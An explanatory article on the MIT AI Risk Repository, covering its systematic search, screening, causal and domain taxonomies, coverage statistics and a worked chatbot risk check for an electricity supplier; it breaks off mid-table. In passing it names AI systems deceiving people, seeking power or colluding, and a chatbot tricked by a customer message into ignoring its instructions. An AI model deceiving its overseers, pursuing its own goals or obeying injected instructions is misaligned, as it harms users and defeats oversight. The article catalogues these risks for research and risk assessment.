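# The MIT AI Risk Repository: how a catalogue of AI risks is built, classified and used

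## What the repository is and how its risks were collected

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), with two schemes for classifying them. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies the technical and economic foundations of computing, launched it with outside collaborators in August 2024. They collect the risks from source frameworks, which are published documents that propose a list or classification of AI risks, and copy each one into a spreadsheet with a note of its source. Version 4, from December 2025, contains 1,725 entries from 74 source frameworks.

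The MIT AI Risk Initiative maintains the repository and describes its three parts on the page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. The AI Risk Database is a spreadsheet in which every entry has its source's title and authors, a supporting quotation and a page number. The Causal Taxonomy sorts entries by how, when and why a risk arises, and the Domain Taxonomy sorts them by the kind of hazard or harm. Anyone can copy the full database from Google Sheets or OneDrive. According to the Initiative's *About Us* page, most of its output has a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows reuse with credit.

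### The problem of mismatched terms

People who write about AI risk often use one word for different dangers. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the journal article that describes the project, gives the example of "privacy". In one framework the word refers to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data, and in another it means freedom from government surveillance. A developer could stop every leak without reducing surveillance, but a reader who compared the two frameworks by their headings would see the same risk in both. Writers also use different names for the same risk. Psychologists call these two confusions "jingle-jangle fallacies".

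Slattery and colleagues argue that this confusion leads developers to publish risk plans that address relatively few risks, and makes it hard for evaluators to tell whether they have checked the full range. Earlier attempts to merge the lists were mostly narrative reviews, in which authors choose their literature without a systematic search. The few systematic reviews covered particular kinds of system, such as generative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

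Peter Slattery, the project lead, told VentureBeat in *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* that the team had first wanted to understand how organisations were responding to AI risks, and built the catalogue because they needed a full overview of the risks to do so. In *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, described the database to ITPro as a checklist for finding shortcomings in those responses. In the launch announcement from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, Slattery worried that decision-makers who consult incomplete overviews may "develop collective blind spots".

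### Team, funding and launch

Slattery now leads the programme's engagement work. Alexander Saeri, a social psychologist at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in Australia, directs the project, and Thompson supervises it. The journal article's ten authors also include people from KU Leuven in Belgium, MIT CSAIL, the Sydney company Harmony Intelligence, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

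Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, paid for the work. Slattery and colleagues state that the funder had no part in the design, data collection, analysis or reporting. They also declare that two authors, James Dao and Soroush Pour, work for Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks, and that this did not influence the results. Such a company stands to gain if potential clients take a long list of risks seriously. But Dao and Pour supervised and edited the work, while four other authors collected and analysed the data, and outsiders can use the quotations and page numbers to check any entry against its source.

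The launch paper, *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, is dated 14 August 2024 and covers 777 entries from 43 documents. The journal *Patterns* published an enlarged version on 30 March 2026.

### Searching for frameworks

The team ran the project as a systematic review, in which researchers fix their search method and selection rules in advance. They registered their plan in April 2024 on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research. They defined "AI risk" as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI, adapting a definition from the Society for Risk Analysis. This definition is deliberately broad and sets no minimum likelihood or severity, so it covers everything from unlikely catastrophes to common minor problems.

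A document counted as a source framework only if its main purpose was to present a new framework, taxonomy or other structured classification of AI risks, and if those risks extended across several locations and industries. The team excluded documents that only cited or discussed someone else's classification, because it wanted each risk in its original wording.

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven servers for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. A record matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained at least one term from each of three groups:

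- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI";
- "framework", "review" or a word beginning with "taxonom";
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

The first group of search terms does not include "machine learning" or "language model", and the third does not include "ethical issues". The database search would therefore miss a paper whose abstract used only those expressions, though the paper could still enter the repository through citations or a personal suggestion.

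### Screening with machine assistance

The database search returned 13,171 records, too many for two people to read comfortably. Two authors first practised on the same 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21 of them. They then used ASReview, an open-source program for active learning. In active learning, a reviewer labels some records as relevant or irrelevant, and a statistical model learns from those labels to rank the unread records by likely relevance. The reviewer reads from the top of the ranking, and the model updates as new labels come in. Relevant papers should therefore appear early, so the reviewer can stop before reading every record. Each author began by labelling a random 1% of the records, 264 labels in total, and worked independently.

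When to stop is the delicate decision, since every unread record counts as an exclusion. The team adopted four conditions from a published procedure and intended to meet all of them:

1. The reviewers have found every paper on a short list of known key papers.
2. They have screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records.
3. They have screened more than 10% of the records.
4. The last 50 records contained nothing relevant.

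The conditions are designed to achieve a sensitivity of 95%, which means finding 95 of every 100 relevant records, so even a search that works as planned will probably miss a few.

Slattery and colleagues met the last three conditions but not the first. Three of the four key papers had come up, but the fourth was several thousand places further down the ranking, which they attribute to a bug in the model. They switched from a simple classifier based on word frequencies to a neural network that compares sentences by meaning, and trained it on the labels they already had. Both reviewers then found the missing paper within the first two records. They kept reading until 50 records in a row were irrelevant. They then used the first type of model again to look for wrongly rejected papers among those they had excluded, and again stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row.

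The fix was sensible, but the team noticed the fault only because they already knew the paper. A relevant paper that nobody on the team knew could have ranked just as low in the first ranking without anyone noticing. The second model and the final check make such losses less likely, but nobody can tell from four test papers how many relevant papers are still missing.

One reviewer then read the 91 full texts. A second reviewer repeated 10% of this work and agreed every time, though that sample was only about nine texts.

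### Citations, suggestions and the final count

After the database search, the team checked the reference lists of the documents they had accepted (backward searching) and later works that cited those documents (forward searching). They also sent the preliminary list to the people who wrote the accepted documents and to other experts, and asked what was missing. One team member screened everything found in these ways.

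The team found 17,288 unique records and screened 7,945 of them, leaving the other 9,343 unread under the stopping rules. Because the team used the software only for the database search, about seven in ten database records went unread. The team assessed 91 documents in full, and 43 qualified: 21 from the database search, 13 from citation searching and 9 from expert suggestions.

The published flow diagram shows 13,171 records from databases and 4,192 from citations and experts. These add up to 17,363, which is 75 more than the stated total. Overlap between the two groups would explain the difference.

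More than half of the 43 documents came from outside the formal search, which is a good reason to have had a second stage and not to treat the keyword search as exhaustive.

### What the selection rules leave out

After registering the protocol, the team added two exclusion rules. One excluded documents about a single category of risk, and the other excluded documents about the sources of risk or the process of risk assessment. The team disclosed both changes and said they were meant to keep only the most relevant material. The changes still deserve attention, because registration exists to stop researchers from adjusting their rules once they have seen which documents they would include. The second rule also leaves room for judgement. It applies to discussions of risk sources "at a high level of abstraction", yet the team kept Steimers and Schneider's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, one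 of the four key papers.

The rule against single-risk documents probably has the larger effect. It excludes even a detailed study devoted to unfair decision-making, though a general overview that gives unfairness one paragraph contributes an entry to the database. The repository also leaves out frameworks confined to one sector, place or product. Slattery and colleagues advise people with a narrow interest, such as medical diagnostics, to consult their field's specialised taxonomies.

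The team also excluded documents that were not in English, because it lacked the resources to find and translate them. The repository includes Chinese work available in English, such as the *AI Safety Governance Framework* from a Chinese national standards committee, but it may be missing risks discussed mainly in other languages. The team left out book chapters, theses, commentaries and editorials as well, because pilot searches suggested that they would add many records to screen but few relevant ones.

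### From documents to entries

Five of the repository's authors extracted the risks from the accepted documents, using a template they had first tested on random samples. It had fields for the name and description of each risk category and subcategory, and for the page number. They aimed to record each risk as its original authors presented it, without interpretation. Each extractor worked alone and brought doubtful cases to regular meetings. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people extract risks from every document would have made error and bias less likely.

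Because the repository copies risks faithfully from its sources, several entries can describe the same risk. If a framework has a heading "privacy risks" and under it the item "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", both become entries. If ten frameworks include the same leak, the database gains at least ten entries. The collection also includes three closely related taxonomies by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which repeat much of one another. The repetition lets a reader see how different authors describe the same danger, but it makes the total number of entries a poor measure of how many dangers there are.

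Reports on the project often mistake its entries for distinct risks. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, wrote of "777 different risks", and even Slattery and colleagues refer in one passage to "1,725 distinct risks". The total also includes 87 entries that the team set aside during classification because they did not fit its definition of a risk, such as a heading about regulation that did not explain how regulation might do harm. Two of the 74 documents had no distinct risk categories and supplied no entries.

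The count also depends on how finely an author divides the subject, so a higher count does not necessarily mean greater danger. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) summarises two documents added to the collection in December 2024. A taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues, drawn from government regulations and company policies, has more than 300 categories, while a report by Maham and Küspert on general-purpose AI has three categories with three specific risks in each.

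### Releases since the launch

The team has published four versions. The table takes its release history from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The exact totals come from the two papers and, for April 2025, from *MIT living AI Risk Repository* by the law firm Burges Salmon.

| Version | Date | Documents added | Documents in total | Entries added, as announced | Entries in total |
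|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | about 770 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | about 300 | over 1,000 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | about 600 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | about 200 | 1,725 |

The document counts agree with one another, but the entry counts do not. The announced additions sum to about 1,870, some 145 more than the published total. The clearest mismatch is in the last release, where the exact totals imply 113 new entries but the announcement gives about 200, a difference too large to be ordinary rounding. The team may have merged or deleted older entries, or counted the additions before removing some of them. Version 2 gained only about 300 entries from 13 documents, even though one of those documents was the taxonomy with more than 300 categories, so the team probably did not copy that taxonomy down to its finest level at the time.

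Some pages also still give old totals. Further down the page, the announcement of Version 4 describes the repository as covering over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, and the programme's *About Us* page has similar figures. Anyone who cites a total should name the version.

### How the collection grows, and what happens if it stops

Since the launch, the team has found new documents through recommendations. Anyone can recommend one through a public form or by writing to the project lead, and the team also asks framework authors and other experts for suggestions. At least one reviewer checks each proposal against the selection rules, and the spreadsheet includes a public record of which ones the team accepted and rejected. From Version 2 onwards, a single author has extracted and classified the new entries, referring unclear cases to the core team.

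Between May 2024 and March 2025 the team received 44 recommendations and accepted 22. From then until December 2025 they received 78 and accepted 9. These figures support Slattery and colleagues' claim that the repository is actively maintained, and they also show that the character of the collection has changed. Only 21 of its 74 documents came from the systematic search of April 2024, and the team describes no repeat of that search. The inclusion of more recent documents depends on somebody knowing of both the document and the project, which favours work that already circulates among the team's contacts.

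At the end of 2024 the team planned to publish quarterly updates in 2025, but published only two that year. The journal article describes two review cycles a year. In August 2026 the latest release in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's site index was still the one from December 2025, so frameworks that first appeared in 2026 were not yet in the database.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository's long-term future depends on continued institutional support. They have tried to make it easy for a small team to maintain by using standard templates and written procedures. They promise that if they can no longer maintain it, they will state clearly on the website that it has become a static archive, but they do not promise to find a successor.

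## How a risk is classified by cause and by domain

The entries in the AI Risk Database keep the wording of more than 70 documents, so they are hard to compare without common categories. Slattery and colleagues built those categories with best-fit framework synthesis, a review method that starts from an existing classification and revises it until it fits the collected material.

### Revising a borrowed scheme

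Researchers who organise a large body of writing can file everything under a structure they chose beforehand, or they can start without one and look for patterns as they read. Best-fit framework synthesis combines the two approaches:

1. Choose the published scheme that best suits the purpose.
2. Use it to code a sample of entries, which means assigning each one to a category.
3. Look for themes among the entries that do not fit.
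4. Rename, add or rearrange categories to make room for those themes.
5. Code more entries with the revised scheme, and repeat until it no longer needs changing.

Seven of the ten authors took part in this work. Starting from a published scheme gave them a coherent structure sooner than grouping hundreds of entries from scratch would have. They acknowledge that the starting scheme also acts as a "lens". If an entry fits an inherited category tolerably well, coders have little reason to ask whether a different one would suit it better. The team tried to limit this effect by coding the exact wording of each entry rather than what its author might have meant. That rule discourages coders from reinterpreting an entry, but it doesn't change the categories they can choose from.

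The repository classifies risks in two taxonomies, by cause and by domain, because the team found that one scheme was not enough. Some source frameworks explain how, when or why AI becomes dangerous, using broad categories such as "diffusion of responsibility". Others list particular hazards and harms, such as "noisy training data", without exploring their causes. Noisy data might result from a simple mistake or from a project in which nobody was responsible for checking it, so neither kind of list fits inside the other. Users can filter the database by either taxonomy or by both together.

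### The Causal Taxonomy

For causes, the team started from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 paper *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*. They chose it because it was simple and comprehensive, defined its categories, and ranked fifth by citations among the papers they had found. (By a later count of the enlarged collection it had dropped to 17th.) Yampolskiy asks when an AI system becomes dangerous and how, which gives eight pathways:

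| | On purpose | By mistake | Through the environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A | C | E | G |
| After deployment | B | D | F | H |

The first three columns list external causes. In pathways G and H, the danger comes from the AI system itself, for instance when it repeatedly improves its own abilities.

To make the grid usable for coding, the team split Yampolskiy's "how" into two variables. "Cause" recorded whether the risk came from inside or outside the AI system, and "intent" recorded whether it was deliberate. Timing was the third variable, and all three also had levels for "both" and "unclear". The split allowed combinations that the grid lacks, such as an AI system that deliberately deceives people to pursue its own goal. Yampolskiy's deliberate pathways all have an external cause.

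Three rounds of revision followed. In the first, three authors coded a set of entries and found "cause" too broad, because a risk's intent and timing also seemed to be part of its cause. They had in practice been recording who or what acted, so they renamed the variable "actor". Coders had used "environmental", then a level of intent, only when a risk had no actor, so it was moved to the actor variable. A further change separated ambiguous actors from actors that were neither human nor AI, such as the aliens in one paper.

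In the second round, two authors found that most of the clearly described risks fell under one of two main levels for each variable. They reduced each variable to those two levels plus "Other", which undid the separation they had just made.

Four experts and potential users reviewed the scheme in the third round. One argued that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, since a gun used to kill someone is not an actor. The team changed the word to "entity", which covers both. They also rewrote the definitions of intent, which two coders had found underspecified. Another expert suggested recording severity and probability, but the team left this for future work, so the causal codes include neither.

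The final scheme has nine levels:

| Variable | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | Choosing poor training data |
| Entity | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk | Generating harmful content |
| Entity | Other | Something else causes the risk, or the cause is ambiguous | A complex set of development tools that people or AI could exploit |
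| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Programming an AI system to deceive |
| Intent | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | Bias that develops from incomplete training data |
| Intent | Other | The source does not clearly specify intent | Privacy problems with external tools |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | Coding errors that make a model vulnerable |
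| Timing | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | Misuse of AI for harmful purposes |
| Timing | Other | The source does not clearly specify a time | Poor resilience to attacks |

Each coded entry gets exactly one level of each variable, which allows 27 combinations. If both main levels apply, the coder chooses "Other". Yampolskiy did not define deployment, so the team took it to mean use by end users, not just developers.

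"Intentional" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. A company that automates its call centre may not want its staff to lose their jobs, but if it expects them to, the outcome counts as intentional under this definition.

Some entries have no causal codes. In the April 2025 version, the team coded 1,390 of the 1,612 entries. Another 135 contained too little information to code, and the team had set aside the remaining 87 as not being risks.

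### The Domain Taxonomy

For hazards and harms, the team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2022). It was among the most cited works in the collection, had one of the most comprehensive sets of categories, and was part of a series developed over several publications. Its six areas are discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Weidinger and colleagues divide these into 20 narrower risks, labelling ten as observed and ten as anticipated. The Domain Taxonomy does not separate observed risks from anticipated ones.

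Alexander Saeri, the project's director, coded a first set of 100 entries with this scheme. The entries that most often didn't fit were about AI safety and technical failures, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers or weak governance. The team created a seventh domain for safety and technical failures, grouped security with privacy, and added competition and governance to the socioeconomic domain.

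After another 100 entries, the team reworded labels that made sense only for text-generating systems. They say they also added AI welfare at this point, though their table for the previous round already includes "AI sentience and rights". They put AI welfare under system safety, reasoning that "safety" could mean protecting AI systems from humans as well as protecting humans from AI systems.

Saeri then coded the remaining 577 of the original 777 entries. The category for AI systems that pursue their own goals turned out to mix what a system does with what it can do, so the team made dangerous capabilities a separate subdomain. This raised the number of subdomains from 22 to 23, the number given in the Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025), a project summary for that year's AI Action Summit.

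The 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, covers dangers that arise when AI systems interact with each other. Burges Salmon lists it among the changes in Version 3, released in April 2025. The subdomain cannot have been part of the December 2024 release, because its description relies on a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues.

| Domain | Subdomain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination & toxicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unequal treatment of people or groups, often by race or gender |
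| | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Abusive, unsafe or inappropriate material, including harmful advice |
| | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Lower accuracy or usefulness for some groups |
| 2. Privacy & security | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | Obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information |
| | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Exploitable weaknesses in AI systems, their software tools or hardware |
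| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information | Falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently |
| | 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalised misinformation that weakens a shared view of the facts |
| 4. Malicious actors & misuse | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Propaganda, censorship and malicious mass surveillance |
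| | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Malicious software, new or improved weapons, and their use |
| | 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Cheating, impersonation, blackmail and humiliating imagery |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Misplaced trust in AI systems, and emotional or material dependence |
| | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Loss of control over important decisions |
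| 6. Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Concentration of power among those who own or control AI |
| | 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Automation of jobs, worse work and exploitative dependence on employers |
| | 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI-generated work that undermines human creators |
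| | 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Races between developers or states that encourage unsafe releases |
| | 6.5 Governance failure | Regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI |
| | 6.6 Environmental harm | Energy use, materials and carbon emissions |
| 7. AI system safety, failures & limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Behaviour that conflicts with what people want or value, such as deceiving them or seeking power |
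| | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Abilities that could enable mass harm, such as manipulation or hacking |
| | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Unreliable performance, especially in critical uses |
| | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Decisions that people cannot understand, explain or correct |
| | 7.5 AI welfare and rights | The treatment of AI systems that may be sentient |
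| | 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems |

The table uses the paper's numbering, in which 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website swaps these two numbers. Data from the two sources can be combined correctly by matching subdomains by name, but matching by number would mix up the two categories.

Six of the seven domains come from a taxonomy of harms from language models, which was the starting point for the classification. The seventh holds most of what that taxonomy left out, from unreliable software to the rights of sentient machines. If the classification had started from a list of engineering failures, it would probably have divided the seventh domain into more categories and the social harms into fewer.

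### Three risks classified

Slattery and colleagues give the example of a person who uses a language model to generate fake news for political gain. In Yampolskiy's grid this is pathway B. In the Causal Taxonomy the entity is Human, the intent is Intentional and the timing is Post-deployment. The example fits better under subdomain 4.1, on disinformation, than under subdomain 3.1, in the Misinformation domain, because 3.1 covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently.

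The energy use of generative models is harder to classify. One entry describes their need for electricity, cooling water and hardware containing rare metals. Slattery and colleagues code its timing as Other because the risk may occur both before and after deployment, and it clearly belongs in 6.6 (environmental harm). The entity is less obvious, because the entry is about the models, but people decide to build and run them, and the text does not mention a decision by either. Coders have evidently met this problem often, since no entity level accounts for even half of the entries on environmental harm.

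A risk's causal codes depend on how the source words it. Suppose two documents describe the same biased hiring system. The first says that developers unwittingly built a bias into it by choosing incomplete training records, so the correct codes are Human, Unintentional and Pre-deployment. The second says that the system, once in use, makes decisions that unexpectedly disadvantage women, so the codes are AI, Unintentional and Post-deployment. Both entries belong in subdomain 1.1, but two of their three causal codes differ.

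The entity code therefore records how an author described a risk, and is a poor guide to who is responsible for it. Slattery and colleagues similarly note that many sources present a risk as being about AI even though people would have to act differently to reduce it.

### Problems with the categories

Slattery and colleagues criticise earlier taxonomies of AI risk for letting one risk belong to several categories. They accept that their own domains also overlap, because the risks are connected, so they put each entry in the single most relevant subdomain. This keeps the totals simple, but a user who filters for Misinformation will not see a fake-news entry that a coder has put under Malicious actors.

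A risk involving weapons can fit more than one subdomain. Subdomain 4.2 covers people who use AI to develop weapons, and 7.2 covers an AI system's ability to help them. An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target because of unreliable software could also belong in 7.3. The team usually treats autonomous weapons as a matter of deliberate human decisions, so 4.2 is the likelier choice. That convention is reasonable, but a user who looks for technical failures only in 7.3 could miss some that involve autonomous weapons.

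*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis et al., 2024) raises the more basic objection that the two taxonomies do not cleanly separate cause from effect, since some domains, such as system safety and failures, can also be causes. It proposes one taxonomy for harms and another for the sources of risk. The objection is sound, and it also applies to competition and governance failure, which matter mainly because of the harms they lead to. The Domain Taxonomy deliberately includes both hazards and harms. As a result, an unreliable medical system and the bad advice it gives a patient can appear in different domains, with nothing in the codes to connect them.

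The "Other" code loses information in a similar way. As an entity code, it can mean that humans and AI could both cause the risk, that something else causes it, or that the source is vague. A clear description of an interaction between a person and an AI system may therefore get the same code as a sentence that leaves the cause unclear. The team's early drafts had separate codes for "both" and "unclear". Merging them made the scheme easier to use, which was the team's stated reason, but anyone who wants to study interactions now has to go back to the quotations.

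The timing variable assumes that deployment happens at one moment, but developers may release a system to a few testers, then to the public, and continue to train it afterwards. It is also unclear whether to classify a risk by when the problem begins or by when it causes harm. The team gives coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk, but an attacker may not exploit such an error until years after release.

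### Agreement between coders

Three authors coded the entries against the taxonomies and discussed cases with the team where necessary. Each entry had only one coder, so there is no agreement rate like the one the team reported for screening search results. Written definitions and discussion help when a coder recognises that a case is difficult, but they help less when one person finds an entry obvious and another would have coded it differently.

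Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outside users would choose the same codes. In a simple test, several people who did not build the scheme would independently code the same sample of entries, and the team would compare their codes for each variable and subdomain. The results would also matter beyond the database, because the repository's website includes an analysis that uses a language model to rate governance documents against the same domains.

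One outside comparison suggests that people might disagree about where a risk belongs. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) maps MIT's subdomains by hand onto a taxonomy of AI risks drawn from Reddit discussions. It matches AI-assisted malware with subdomains 2.2 (security of AI systems) and 7.2 (dangerous capabilities), although MIT's definitions place the use of AI to write malware in 4.2. The mapping allows several matches for each subdomain, so it does not measure coding errors, but it shows that careful readers can connect one risk with several parts of the scheme.

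## Using the catalogue to compare frameworks and check a risk assessment

Once every entry has a subdomain, a reader can see which risks each source framework mentions and which it omits. Slattery and colleagues measure this as coverage, the share of domains or subdomains that a framework mentions at least once. A framework that gives privacy a single line therefore scores the same on that subdomain as one that gives it a chapter.

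### What the source frameworks cover

The frameworks mention between 1 and 20 of the 24 subdomains, with a median of 8. The table gives the results by domain and leaves out the two documents that had nothing to code.

| Domain | Share of documents | Share of entries | Most mentioned subdomain | Least mentioned subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination & toxicity | 70% | 14% | Unfair discrimination (63%) | Unequal performance (16%) |
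| Privacy & security | 67% | 13% | Compromise of privacy (56%) | Security vulnerabilities (34%) |
| Misinformation | 47% | 5% | False information (37%) | Pollution of information ecosystem (16%) |
| Malicious actors & misuse | 73% | 16% | Cyberattacks and weapons (60%) | Fraud and scams (37%) |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | 7% | Loss of human agency (34%) | Overreliance (33%) |
| Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 77% | 19% | Inequality and jobs (44%) | Competitive dynamics (21%) |
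| AI system safety, failures & limitations | 78% | 26% | Lack of capability or robustness (56%) | AI welfare (3%) |

Coverage looks much better by domain than by subdomain. The average framework mentions 67% of the seven domains but only 8 of the 24 subdomains, or a third. The generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has entries in all seven domains but misses 14 subdomains. A company that checked its plans against the domains alone could easily think, mistakenly, that it had considered everything.

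Misinformation has the lowest figure, 47%, partly because the repository counts deliberate falsehoods under malicious actors, in a subdomain that 51% of the documents mention. The 47% therefore understates how many frameworks discuss false content made with AI.

Multi-agent risks appear in five of the 74 documents (7%) and AI welfare in two (3%). Slattery and colleagues suggest that future frameworks should pay more attention to both. But only 11 of the documents date from 2025 and none from 2026, so these figures are weak evidence of how much attention either subject gets now.

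### Broad and narrow frameworks

Four of the source frameworks show how much coverage depends on purpose:

| Framework | Purpose | Subdomains mentioned | Among those missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) | Support standards for general-purpose AI | 20 | Unequal performance, AI welfare |
| NIST (2024) | Help organisations manage generative AI | 10 | AI pursuing its own goals, competitive dynamics |
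| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Survey catastrophic risks | 6 | Discrimination, privacy |
| Hammond and colleagues (2025) | Analyse risks from AI systems that interact | 1 | Everything except multi-agent risks |

Hendrycks and colleagues left out biased hiring software because they set out to write about catastrophes. Their low score would matter to a company that used their paper as its only checklist. Gipiškis and colleagues needed a much longer list because they wanted to help people write standards for systems with many possible uses.

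The score of the report by Hammond and colleagues also depends on how MIT defined its subdomains. The report describes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion), along with risk factors such as security weaknesses and feedback loops. MIT files all of this under one subdomain. Without that subdomain, coders would probably have spread the material over several others, and the same report would have scored higher.

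A framework can also cover a subject that has no category in the MIT repository. Coghlan and Parker's 2023 paper on harm to animals from AI matches only one of the repository's 24 subdomains, environmental harm. Because animals have no subdomain, a company could tick "environmental harm" for its electricity use without ever considering harm to animals.

Coverage therefore partly measures how closely a framework resembles MIT's scheme. Two of the documents together mention all 24 subdomains. One is the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, from which MIT developed its domains. The other is a 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks by Risto Uuk, Peter Slattery and colleagues. Uuk and Slattery also co-wrote the repository paper.

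### Checking an organisation's own list

Slattery and colleagues recommend using the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. They also suggest that organisations can show due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain.

Suppose an electricity supplier uses a language model to answer customers' questions about their bills and to recommend payment plans. It has a list of nine risks, and it begins by matching each one to the closest subdomain:

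| Risk on the supplier's list | Subdomain |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gives the wrong tariff | 3.1 False or misleading information |
| It invents a refund rule | 3.1 False or misleading information |
| It reveals one customer's details to another | 2.1 Compromise of privacy |
| Staff paste customer records into an outside tool | 2.1 Compromise of privacy |
| A customer's message tricks it into ignoring its instructions | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
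| It sends abusive replies | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content |
| It makes mistakes about unusual bills | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
| Nobody can explain why it recommended a plan | 7.4 Lack of transparency |
| The model's developer raises its prices | None |

The price rise is an ordinary business risk, so it stays on the list but doesn't count toward coverage. The other eight risks fall into six of the 24 subdomains, which is 25% coverage, and four of the seven domains, which is 57%.

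The supplier then filters the database for each of the 18 missing subdomains and reads the entries. This is the most useful part, because the headings alone can seem irrelevant. For example, the literature on "unfair discrimination" includes people wrongly refused loans, which is relevant to electricity bills because a payment plan is a form of credit. Under "unequal performance", writers describe models that work less well in some languages, so the supplier should consider customers who write in their second language.

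After reading, the supplier decides that six of the missing subdomains apply: unfair discrimination, unequal performance, fraud, overreliance, employment quality and environmental harm. It adds a risk for each and records why the other 12 do not apply. For multi-agent risks, it might write that the chatbot talks only to people, and that it will reconsider if customers start using AI assistants to negotiate their bills. Recording a specific reason instead of "not relevant" lets someone check the decision later.

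The revised list covers 12 of the 24 subdomains, or 50%. Those 12 are all the subdomains the supplier considers applicable, and the earlier list covered only half of them. The share of applicable subdomains covered is more informative than the share of all 24, but the supplier can easily inflate it by dismissing subdomains the list doesn't cover. Neither figure shows whether the supplier has done anything about the risks.

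This check will miss some risks. ITPro reported that the repository's team warned at the launch that the database might lack emerging risks and risks specific to one field. The supplier would have to know from its own experience that some households depend on electricity for medical equipment, and that a wrong answer about disconnection could endanger them.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) applies the same method to a real document, OpenAI's policy for severe dangers. It maps the risks that the policy prioritises for evaluation to MIT's subdomains. Readers should interpret gaps in such a policy as carefully as gaps in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. If a policy deals only with severe harm, they should check whether the company handles a missing subdomain somewhere else.

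*Regulating AI* (2026) compares the percentage of reports by US state committees on AI that mention each risk with the percentage of the repository's sources that do. Its coders could assign a risk to more than one subdomain, but MIT's coders had to choose one. This could make the committees look more thorough than the repository's sources even where both discuss the same risks.

### Why the counts mislead

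Entry counts can mislead about how widely a risk is discussed, because one document can supply many entries. Multi-agent risks account for 3% of the entries and competitive dynamics for only 1%, yet competitive dynamics appear in 21% of the documents, three times as many as multi-agent risks. The roughly 45 entries on multi-agent risks come from five documents, and most are probably from the report by Hammond and colleagues, which is devoted to the subject.

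Counting documents is better, but the documents are not independent of each other either. The 74 include three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, two editions of the International AI Safety Report and two versions of a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Another 20 are narrative reviews, which mostly repeat risks described elsewhere. Authors in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Germany produced about three-quarters of the collection.

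The published percentages for AI welfare imply that the subdomain has only three entries, so the finding that humans cause 67% of these risks means that two of the three attribute the risk to humans.

The database does not record how likely or serious a risk is, and even a perfect count of the literature would not show this. Documents may mention discrimination more often than a newer danger because discrimination is well documented and few people have studied the newer danger. Only 12 of the 74 documents explicitly define risk. Expert ratings need similar care. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, warns that its low ratings for AI welfare do not mean the subject is unimportant.

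The database can show which risks people overlook, but judging their importance requires other evidence, so it can only partly meet one of the project's original aims. In the launch announcement from MIT CSAIL, Neil Thompson said the team would want to notice if everyone focused on one type of risk while "overlooking others of similar importance".

### What regulators can learn from the causal codes

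The causal figures describe the 1,480 entries that contained enough information to code:

| Variable | Main levels | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38% | 20% |
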